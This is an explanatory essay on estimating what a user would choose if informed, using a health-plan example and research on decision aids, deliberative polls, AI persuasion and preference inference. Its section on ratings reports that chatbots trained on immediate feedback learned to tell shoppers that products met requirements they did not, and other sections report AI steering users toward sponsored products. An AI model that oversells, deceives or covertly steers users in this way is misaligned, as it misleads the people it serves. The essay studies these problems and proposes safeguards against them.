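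When a user changes her mind, the AI should therefore check whether she changed it by a sensible amount. If the health-plan user believed her chance of a hospital stay was 40%, learning that it is 20% should lower the most she would pay for plan B from 900 to about 500. If she now says 100, the corrected probability doesn't fully explain the change. Perhaps she took the information as a hint that plan B is a bad deal. If so, her new choice may be no closer to an informed one than her old choice was.

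### What happens when patients get better information

Most of the evidence on informing people about real decisions comes from medicine. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the benefits and harms of a patient's options and helps the patient work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* (2024) pools 209 randomised trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the proportion of people with an accurate idea of the risks, but made no difference to regret.

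People who used an aid were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched what they said mattered to them, although this figure comes from only 21 of the trials. An AI could check for the same match. If a user says that avoiding large bills matters most to her and then picks plan A, the AI has a reason to go over the decision with her again. A weakness of this test is that the aid also helps people decide what matters to them, so it can influence both their choice and the values it is compared with.

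The effect of decision aids on people's choices depended on the decision. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), an earlier edition of the same review, found that decision aids reduced the number of people choosing major elective surgery by about 14%, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. They reduced the number of men choosing a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, by 12%. They increased the number of people starting a new diabetes medication by 65%, though only 447 people took part in those trials. For most other tests there was no difference. So an AI cannot assume that informed people generally want more treatment or less.

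It also helps to check what the user already knows before informing them. *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making* analyses a trial in which the proportion of patients who could identify the most effective ways to reduce their risk of heart disease rose from 54% to 82% after they used a decision aid. All of them already knew that quitting smoking helps, but only 68% knew that daily aspirin does, compared with 95% afterwards. If a patient who learned about aspirin from the aid then decides to take it, the new knowledge is a plausible reason, but if she decides to quit smoking, something else probably changed her mind, because she already knew that quitting helps.

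Researchers have begun to test language models as the source of the information. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, studied 189 emergency patients with advanced cancer. Each patient read advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek, and the researchers measured how their preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed. The average change differed from the clinician group's by 0.3 points in the ChatGPT group and 0.1 points in the DeepSeek group. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a shortfall of up to 1.7 points. Patients' satisfaction with the advice did not differ significantly, although the researchers conclude that patients were more satisfied with the models' advice.

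The trial is good evidence that advice from these models moved the average preference about as much as advice from a clinician did, but weak evidence about informed choice. Every patient received advice, so the trial cannot separate the effect of reading it from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Advice can also include a recommendation, which a patient may follow without understanding the facts behind it.

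### Several days of information and discussion

A deliberative poll also uses the before-and-after method, but does much more to inform people. The organisers survey a random sample and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, to discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the same survey again. Many of these polls also survey a control group that doesn't attend, to show how much opinion would have shifted anyway.

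People can change their minds a lot under these conditions. America in One Room, a deliberative poll in Texas in 2019, brought together about 500 American voters for four days. At the start, about 80% of the Republicans thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. By the end, about 40% did.

People often need time to reach a considered view, because they have to hear objections and find out which of their own reasons hold up. A deliberative poll provides that time, so its results may be closer to Y(full), the choice after all the relevant information, than a choice made two minutes after reading a screen. But participants also influence each other, and the poll cannot show whether people changed their minds because of the facts, the arguments or the other participants. An opinion about immigration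 policy also has no consequences for the person who gives it, unlike a choice of health plan. An AI can use the simplest part of the method by giving the user the information and asking again a few days later.

### Would more information reverse the choice?

The revised choice is an observation of Y(k) for the package the user received. It is evidence about Y(full) only if further information would not reverse it. The AI can test this by giving her one package after another and recording the most she would pay for plan B each time. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

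| What she has just learned | Most she would pay extra for plan B | Choice when plan B costs 600 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | Plan B |
| Her chance of a hospital stay is 20% | 500 | Plan A |
| The hospital wants its 2,000 within 30 days | 650 | Plan B |
| The hospital also accepts interest-free instalments | 520 | Plan A |

An AI that stopped after the second package would have settled on plan B, but after the first or third it would have settled on plan A. The answer is still fragile because her price is now only 80 away from the point where she would switch back, and every package so far has moved it by at least 130. If she would pay only 100 extra, a single further fact would be much less likely to change her plan. In the light-bulb experiment, the cost information raised people's prices by an average of $2 to $4 for most starting points. Someone who would pay $8 more for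 the incandescent pack would probably have kept it after learning about running costs, though a different fact might still have persuaded them to switch.

The AI should start with the facts most likely to reverse the current choice, including the best case for the other plan. A choice that survives those facts is better evidence of what the user would choose if informed than one that survives ten facts that all favor the same plan. The order of the facts can also affect the choice, as the Norwegian trial on blood-pressure medication showed. The AI can test for this by randomly varying the order across many users and checking whether they end up with the same choices on average. It can't run this test on a single user, who may be tired or unwilling to change her answer again by the fourth package of information.

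Successive packages of information can contain only what somebody already knows. In 2013, a Cochrane review of five trials found no significant effect of PSA screening on deaths from prostate cancer. Cochrane's updated review, *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?* (2026), finds that screening probably prevents about 2 deaths from prostate cancer per 1,000 men over 23 years, while leading to 36 more diagnoses, some of cancers that would never have caused harm. A man who turned down the test after reading the 2013 results made an informed choice by the standards of the time. He might still turn it down today, but his earlier decision is no longer good evidence that he would.

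### When the choice stays the same

People often learn a lot from an information package and still choose as before. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which combines the results of many earlier reviews, finds that decision aids clearly improved knowledge about cancer screening but had no significant effect on how many people were screened. Many participants may have had a settled preference that the new facts did not change. Others may have changed their choices in opposite directions, which an average would hide. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the participants had learned something.

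Sometimes a person changes her mind but does not act on it. In a small trial, *Effects of Web-Based Decision Aid to Support Cervical Cancer Screening Decision*, 23 of 72 young working women who used a decision aid went for screening, compared with 4 of 66 who did not use one. The women who did not go often said they were too busy, it cost too much or they had not yet made an appointment. Some of them may have wanted the test, but an AI that looks only at behaviour would record them as unpersuaded. It should also ask what the user would choose if the obstacle were gone.

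An unchanged choice can be hard to interpret, as in Allcott and Taubinsky's light bulb experiment in four hardware stores. Research assistants showed about half of 1,087 customers what each type of bulb would cost to run, based on the customer's own use, and spent about three minutes discussing it with them. Among customers who then bought suitable bulbs, the information raised the share choosing fluorescent ones by only 0.4 percentage points, and an effect of more than about 6 points was unlikely. An extra 20% discount on fluorescent bulbs, which the researchers gave to a random half of customers, raised their share by about ten points, so many customers had not firmly made up their minds before they arrived. The information may have had little effect because customers already knew about the running costs from store displays, or because they lost track of the new information among hundreds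 of products.

An AI can use a price in the same way to check whether an unchanged choice is evidence of an informed preference. If the health-plan user keeps plan B after hearing the 20% figure, the AI can ask whether she would still keep it if it cost 2,500 extra a year. At that price, plan B would leave her worse off even in a year when she goes to hospital, so disliking risk could not justify keeping it. If she says no and can explain the 20% figure in her own words, she probably has a settled preference for plan B at its real price. If she says yes, she is either not paying attention or values something about plan B that the AI has left out.

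## How can an AI inform a user without steering the choice?

When an AI informs a user and observes her revised choice, that choice may reflect the facts the AI selected as much as her own preferences. In the earlier example, the health-plan user chose plan B after learning that the hospital wants its 2,000 within 30 days, and plan A after learning that it also accepts instalments. An AI that had predicted plan A could keep adding true facts until she chose it, then stop and count its prediction as correct.

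An AI can steer a user's choice without intending to. If it expects plan A to suit her, it may judge the facts in favour of plan A to be more relevant.

An AI informs a user so that the facts can influence her choice. If she hears that her chance of a hospital stay is 20% and switches plans for that reason, the AI has changed her mind in the right way. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. A one-sided selection of true facts falls somewhere between the two, because the user can inspect the reasons she hears but can't weigh the ones the AI left out.

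### How far a conversation can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 text conversations, most of them about UK policy. In the policy conversations, an AI or a human tried to persuade the other person of a particular position, typically for about 14 minutes. The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

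The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, which is also what an AI would give the health-plan user. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the models made about 12 claims and were only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A user's feeling that she is well informed is therefore poor evidence that she is.

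Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That does little to help a user who signs up for a year of insurance on the day of the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. But a user who asks an AI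 to explain two health plans has chosen to have a focused conversation about her decision. The 21-point effect is the more relevant warning for her, although it comes from an AI that was trying to persuade.

Telling an AI to inform rather than persuade may not change its influence much. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), AI models talked to Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The conversations reduced belief about as much when the AI was told to inform as when it was told to persuade, and the effect was also similar when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Only telling the AI to avoid facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. This is encouraging because it suggests that people were persuaded by evidence rather than charm. But the AI told to inform still gave counterarguments to one side, so the instruction did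 not produce a balanced selection of arguments.

In that experiment, the evidence mostly supported one side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could move belief substantially in both directions. This is clearer evidence of steering than a study in which the AI always argues for the same position, because what participants came to believe depended on the side researchers had assigned to the model. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracies. That instruction would help less when a user is choosing between health plans, because an AI can argue for either plan using only true facts.

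Steering also works on real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people pick an e-book to receive. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book if promotion had no effect. When an ordinary search engine gave those books sponsored placement, 22.4% of people picked one. When an AI talked the books up, 61.2% did, and most of them didn't notice the promotion. An AI that earned a commission on plan B could lead many users to choose it in the same way, and their choices would appear informed.

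### Why ratings can reward overselling

An AI can also learn to steer without anyone asking it to. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people rate advice before they know how it turned out.

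Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the state of the world, and θ her preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is how well things can be expected to go for her, by her own preferences, given what she will do next. Her foresight value is the average of this over what she believes about the world:

V_foresight(z) = E_{s ~ b(s | z)} [ EU(s, z; θ) ],

where b(s | z) is her belief after the conversation. The hindsight value replaces her belief with the predictions of a world model, P_W, which is a separate model of what is likely to happen:

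V_hindsight(z) = E_{s ~ P_W(s)} [ EU(s, z; θ) ].

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines which plan she buys. In the foresight value, it also determines how well she expects the plan to work out, and an AI can raise that expectation just by talking.

Suppose the true risk is 20%, and the user cares only about average cost and believes whatever the AI tells her about the risk. The table shows how much her choice is worth compared with plan A.

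| What the AI says the risk is | She buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Plan A | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Plan B | 0.4 × 2,000 − 600 = 200 | 0.2 × 2,000 − 600 = −200 |

If the user rates the AI at the end of the conversation, exaggeration earns a higher rating than honesty, because she thinks she has found a bargain. Training on such ratings teaches the AI to exaggerate. If she rates it after seeing how things turn out, the honest answer gets a higher rating on average.

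Waiting for real outcomes would take a year and would let people come to harm. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A real or simulated user talks to the AI and makes a choice.
2. The world model simulates what happens next, without seeing the conversation.
3. The user sees the simulated outcome and then judges the AI's advice.
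4. Training makes the kind of advice she prefers more likely.

The method depends on hiding the conversation from the world model. If the model's input included the AI's claim that the risk was 40%, it might simulate twice as many hospital stays, and exaggerating would again improve the AI's rating. When the simulated outcomes don't depend on what the AI said, the AI can't improve its rating by making the user too optimistic.

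Liang and colleagues point out that this works even if the world model is somewhat wrong, because its mistakes are the same whatever the AI says. But accuracy still matters. If the world model estimated the risk at 35%, plan B would appear to be worth 0.35 × 2,000 − 600 = 100 more than plan A. Training would then reward any advice that got the user to buy plan B, including false advice.

The user also has to see enough of what follows. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1, and the value of a step lies between r_min and r_max. Liang and colleagues show that after N simulated steps, the error in comparing two ways of advising is at most

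γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.5 and values between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5 after one step and about 0.03 after five. A simulation of a year's insurance that ended after January would miss most of the hospital stays.

### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping. A shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. "True utility" is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, true utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

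For training, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) played the shopper, judged the advice and simulated the outcomes. When it judged the advice immediately, one chatbot's average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Chatbots trained this way told shoppers that a product met their requirement when it didn't, or when the listing didn't mention the feature. When the judge saw the simulated outcome first, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

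The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, requested information from a short menu, read replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

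| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost equal, so anyone who asked only whether people were satisfied with the advice would have missed a large difference in its quality. An AI that checks an estimate by asking "Are you happy with this choice?" has the same problem.

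The study is less informative about what people want. The researchers assigned the requirements, so every participant's preference was clear from the start and there was a right answer. The training feedback also came from a language model. To check that feedback, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model preferred the same chatbot as the majority in all ten. But many people can disagree with a majority, and agreement is easier when a product either has a stated feature or lacks it. Agreement would probably be lower on a question like how much a large bill matters.

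Hindsight training also did not always stop the AI from leaving things out. In one case, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and did not mention another that had adjustable racks for $770. In training, the simulated shopper learned only about the product it bought, so it never discovered what it had missed. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the judge full information about all the options. For the health-plan user, this would mean showing the judge what the same year would have cost under both plans.

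Insurance raises a further difficulty, because a good decision often turns out badly. The user stays out of hospital in 80% of simulated years, and in each of those years plan B looks like a waste of 600. If she saw one year at a time and said only which plan was better, she would pick plan A 80% of the time. She would do so even if plan B saved her 5,000 in a year with a hospital stay, which would leave her 400 better off on average. The AI should therefore show her a representative set, such as 100 simulated years of which 20 include a hospital stay, and ask which plan she wants for the coming year. She can then see what the risk means in practice without learning which year she will get.

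### Is influence legitimate if it resembles a deliberative poll?

For many questions, no outcome will show whether an AI's advice was good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll, which gives people balanced briefings and has them discuss the issue. People who want opposite tax policies may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

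The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting and AI chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six language models. About three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that an association at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real connection. The group that talked about travel showed no such association, so the similarity came from discussing the subject, not just from answering the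 same questions twice.

This is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. A deliberative poll's legitimacy comes from how it changes people's minds, but the benchmark measures only the direction of the change. A chatbot that lied to everyone would score well if its lies moved opinion in the same direction as the poll. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a similar change in opinion doesn't prove that a similar process caused it. They also note that experts must choose the contents of a poll's briefing materials, and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does, which would lower its score.

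In Hewitt and colleagues' results, the polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the conversations left it essentially unchanged. They suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. If so, an AI can also steer a user by reinforcing the view she already holds. If she mentions that she likes plan B and the AI mostly gives her reasons to like it, her choice will look stable and well informed even though she has barely heard the other side.

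The benchmark is more useful as a warning sign. If an AI moves many users in the opposite direction from a poll, its developers should read the conversations to find out why, especially if the change benefits the company. There is no poll to compare with when a single user is choosing a health plan, so the AI needs safeguards in how it informs her.

### Safeguards in the choice of facts

One system should estimate the user's choice, and another should write the information without knowing which plan the estimate favours. Nobody involved should earn more from one plan than from the other. Someone should also fix the number of packages in advance, so that the AI can't stop as soon as the user agrees with it. People are bad at spotting false claims, so a separate check has to catch these before the user reads them.

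Written packages make such checks easier and may also be less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with two models moved opinions 41% and 52% more than a fixed message did, or about 3 and 3.6 percentage points more. This implies that the fixed messages still moved opinions by about 7 points. However, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a single message tailored to a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory worked about as well as a whole conversation. Adapting a written package to everything the AI knows about the user may therefore remove much of its protection against persuasion, but a fixed package can't answer her questions.

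The AI can guard against one writer's bias by using several independently written packages. Having a different language model write each one may not be enough. DeliberationBench tested six models from six companies and found no significant overall differences in how they changed people's views. The packages will probably differ more if the writers start from different sources, such as the insurer's documents, a consumer organisation's advice and the accounts of people who have had large hospital bills.

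If there are many users, the AI can give each of them one package at random and compare the results. Suppose 400 users are split equally between four packages, with these made-up results:

| | Package 1 | Package 2 | Package 3 | Package 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose plan A, if the package matters little | 62% | 57% | 65% | 60% |
| Choose plan A, if the package matters a lot | 62% | 35% | 71% | 44% |

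With 100 users per package, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could easily explain the differences in the top row but not those in the bottom row. A result like the top row is good evidence about the group, though an average can hide changes in individuals. All four packages may also omit the same information.

A single user has to read the packages one after another. If she picks plan A each time, her choice seems stable, but she could easily have repeated it by chance. Someone picking at random between two plans would choose the same one all three times in a quarter of three-package trials, and all five times in a sixteenth of five-package trials. People also like to be consistent, so repeated agreement is even weaker evidence of a stable choice. Putting the packages in random order stops the AI from choosing the most favourable order, but the order may still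 affect her choice.

A more direct remedy for omissions is to have one AI argue for plan A and another for plan B, so that each has a reason to mention what the other left out. An advocate for the $770 dishwasher would have brought it up. Some evidence suggests that hearing a second view helps. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that later corrections could undo the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory.

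For the contest to be fair, both advocates should get the same small number of claims, because persuaders who made more claims tended to win in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The two models should also swap sides for a random half of users, in case one is more persuasive. Even then, equal space can make a weak case look strong. If plan B cost more and covered nothing extra, its advocate could still find plenty of points in its favor. The user should therefore see a shared set of basic facts first, including the prices, the 20% risk and what she would pay in a good year and a bad one. These experiments did not test opposing advocates on personal choices like this one, so it is uncertain how well the arrangement would work.

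Warning the user is easier but less reliable. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the AI's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the AI was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. But the AI was correcting a mistake, so the warning made people less willing to accept good information. A warning also doesn't supply the facts the AI left out.

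The AI can also ask again a few weeks later. If the user still knows that her risk is 20% but prefers plan B again, something else about the conversation probably caused her switch to plan A. If she has forgotten the figure, the AI learns much less, because she may have gone back to plan B for the same reason she first bought it.

### When balanced packages lead to different choices

Sometimes the user will choose plan A after one fair package and plan B after another. Before treating this as a failure, the AI should look at how much she would pay for plan B each time. Here are two made-up users, who both switch back and forth because plan B costs 600 extra:

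| Most she would pay extra for plan B | Package 1 | Package 2 | Package 3 | Package 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 560 | 620 | 590 | 640 |
| Beth | 250 | 900 | 400 | 1,100 |

Anna's preferences are stable, although her choice of plan is not. Whichever of her four answers the AI uses, the wrong plan would leave her at most 40 a year worse off, so the AI can recommend either one and tell her that the choice is close. Beth's answers are far apart, and according to one of them, the wrong plan would leave her 500 a year worse off.

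For Beth, the AI should compare the packages. If only packages 2 and 4 include the fact that the hospital requires payment within 30 days, the disagreement comes from a missing fact. The AI can add it to all the packages, though it may then need to test them on new users, because Beth already knows it. The packages may instead contain the same facts and differ only in emphasis, with packages 1 and 3 focusing on the yearly cost and packages 2 and 4 on what a large bill is like. In that case, adding facts probably won't help.

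The AI can then tell Beth that she prefers plan A when she thinks about the yearly cost and plan B when she thinks about a large bill, and ask which concern she wants to base her decision on. This question also influences her, but she can see it and disagree with it. If she has a clear answer, it is better evidence than an average of her four prices. If she doesn't, the AI has no single informed choice to estimate. It should tell her so and leave the decision to her or, if it has to act without her, pick the plan she can most easily change later.

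## Can a user's past behaviour show what they would choose with better information?

Asking a user questions or giving her information takes up her time and can change what she wants. Studying her past purchases does neither, because she has already made them. If an AI could work out which beliefs and preferences led to a purchase, it could replace any false beliefs with true ones in its calculation and estimate what she would have bought instead.

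For this the AI needs a choice model, which is a mathematical account of how a person's beliefs and preferences produce their choices. The usual one says that people pick the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result when they weight each outcome by how likely they think it is. Let u(a, s) be how good option a is for the user in situation s, such as a year with a hospital stay, and let b(s) be the probability she gives that situation. The expected utility of option a is

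EU_b(a) = Σ_s b(s) × u(a, s).

People do not always pick the best option even by their own standards, so most models allow for random error. The chance of picking a is

P(a) = exp(α × EU_b(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(α × EU_b(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. If α is zero, the user picks at random. The larger α is, the more reliably she picks the option she expects to be best.

The AI then takes four steps:

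1. It finds the u, b and α that best fit her past choices.
2. It keeps u and α.
3. It replaces her beliefs b with accurate probabilities.
4. It recomputes P(a).

The result estimates Y(k) for a package k that contains only accurate probabilities. It assumes that learning them would not change her preferences and that she would absorb them fully. Real people absorb less, as the light-bulb experiment showed.

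### One purchase, two explanations

Suppose the user thinks she has a 50% chance of a hospital stay and cares only about average cost. Plan B is then worth 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 to her, so she pays the extra 600. At the true chance of 20%, it is worth only 400, so she would choose plan A if informed.

But she may already know that the chance is 20% and also value peace of mind. If peace of mind is worth more than 200 to her, plan B is worth more than 600 in total, and she would keep it. So an AI can't tell from the purchase alone whether she would keep plan B if informed.

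Watching her for longer may not help. The table compares two users, with α set to 0.01 per unit of money.

| | Thinks the risk is 50%, cares only about cost | Knows the risk is 20%, values peace of mind at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay extra for plan B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of buying plan B at 600 extra | 98% | 98% |
| Most she would pay once she knows the risk is 20% | 400 | 1,000 |
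| Chance of buying plan B once she knows | 12% | 98% |

An AI could watch both users choose between these plans every year, at every possible price, and find no difference between the users. This is a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one answer.

A choice involving a larger bill might distinguish the two users. If plan B saved 4,000 in a hospital year instead of 2,000, the user who believes in a 50% risk would pay up to 2,000 for it. The user who values peace of mind would pay up to 800 + 600 = 1,400, so only the first user would buy the plan at 1,700. This test works only if peace of mind is still worth 600 when the bill doubles. If it is worth 30% of whatever bill the plan removes, its value rises to 1,200 and both users would pay up to 2,000. No combination of bills and prices could then distinguish them.

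### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

The AI doesn't have to commit itself to one explanation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let a program consider many at once. They describe a person by a list θ, which covers what the person likes, what they believe, how much random error they make and how easily they give in to temptation. Bayes' rule then gives each possible θ a probability:

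P(θ | choices) ∝ P(choices | θ) × P(θ).

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who walks across a small town to eat. The short route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, but the person takes a longer route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and ends up at the café. A program that assumed the person knew everything would ignore the noodle shop. Their program also considers that the person may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If the person was confident that it was open, the detour suggests that they like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the detour isn't evidence about whether they like noodles, and they may have been avoiding the doughnuts.

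Evans and colleagues showed 40 people a map of this walk and asked them to explain it. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest. In another test, the person on the map ate doughnuts on two outings and took the long way round to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because someone who avoids a temptation probably doesn't endorse it. Of 50 people who saw the same maps, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. A program that only counted visits would have inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

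These experiments show that the program's inferences about choices somewhat resemble people's. They can't show that the inferences are correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no actual preference to check them against. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. For the health-plan user, the two explanations in the table make the purchase equally likely, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the AI initially assumed a 60% probability that a mistaken belief explained her choice, it will still be at 60% after ten years of purchases.

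### A proof that behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They call the function that describes what a person wants a reward function, R. A planner, p, turns R into behaviour, and includes all of the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. What the person does in every situation is their policy, π, so

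p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the user's policy π, and has to infer both the reward function R and the planner that turns R into π. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because one possible planner produces π whatever R is. So behaviour can't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Three extreme explanations always fit. Applied to the health-plan user, they are:

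- She wants nothing in particular and buys plan B mechanically.
- She is perfectly rational, and buying plan B is exactly what she wants.
- She wants to avoid plan B and is perfectly irrational, so she always does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these three, silly as they seem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each extreme explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so all three are among the simplest available. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include many details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is longer, but they prove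 that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether the user likes plan B or hates it.

In one of their examples, which assumes no strange psychology, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that beats nearly everything. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. Perhaps she wants his money and trusts the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but calling makes sense in both because her beliefs about Bob's cards also differ.

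The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including the one in which the health-plan user has just read that her risk is 20%. An AI with this knowledge could look up her informed choice, Y(k), without separating her preferences from her mistakes. A real AI has seen only her uninformed choices, so it needs that separation to predict the informed one. But it can expose its own errors by informing some users and checking whether they choose as it predicted. Such a test can't show whether the informed choice is what a user really wants, and the theorem shows that this question can't be answered without assumptions.

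People often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. An AI needs such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows only that it can't get them from behaviour, and they don't conclude that the task is hopeless.

### What can break the tie

One remedy is to measure the user's beliefs, for instance with the question about hospital stays discussed earlier. The AI also needs to know the most she would pay for plan B before she is informed, because a single purchase doesn't show how much she values peace of mind. Suppose she answers 50%, so plan B's savings are worth 1,000 to her, and she paid 600 for it. After she learns the true risk, the savings are worth only 400 to her. If the most she would have paid before was 1,000, peace of mind adds nothing and she would switch. If it was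 1,300, peace of mind is worth 300 to her, so she would now pay up to 700 and would keep plan B.

The AI can also look for choices the user made when she clearly knew the odds. For example, it would help to see Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to use people's repeated choices between two options under uncertainty to learn how they trade off one kind of mistake against the other. Surprisingly, it finds that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that they can be identified even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

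In the health plan example, uncertainty makes the user's choices more informative. If she knew for certain that she would go to hospital, she would buy plan B whether or not she valued peace of mind, so her choice would reveal little. Suppose instead that she has faced similar offers with the risk printed on them, and she starts buying protection when the risk reaches 10%. At 10%, the expected savings are 200 and the price is 600, so peace of mind must be worth about 400 to her, and she would keep plan B at 20%. If she starts buying only at 25%, peace of mind is worth about 100, and she would switch to plan A at 20%. The AI still has to assume that she believed the printed figures and that she feels the same about hospital bills as about whatever the earlier offers covered.

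A third remedy is to assume something about how people overlook information. In *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2025) consider shoppers who see some features of a product at once and others only if they look further. Suppose a hotel charges a fee that appears only after a click, and half of the customers never click. Raising the fee by 10 will then put off about half as many people as raising the room price by 10. A standard model, which assumes everyone saw the fee, will estimate that people mind fees half as much as prices, even though those who saw the fee minded it just as much.

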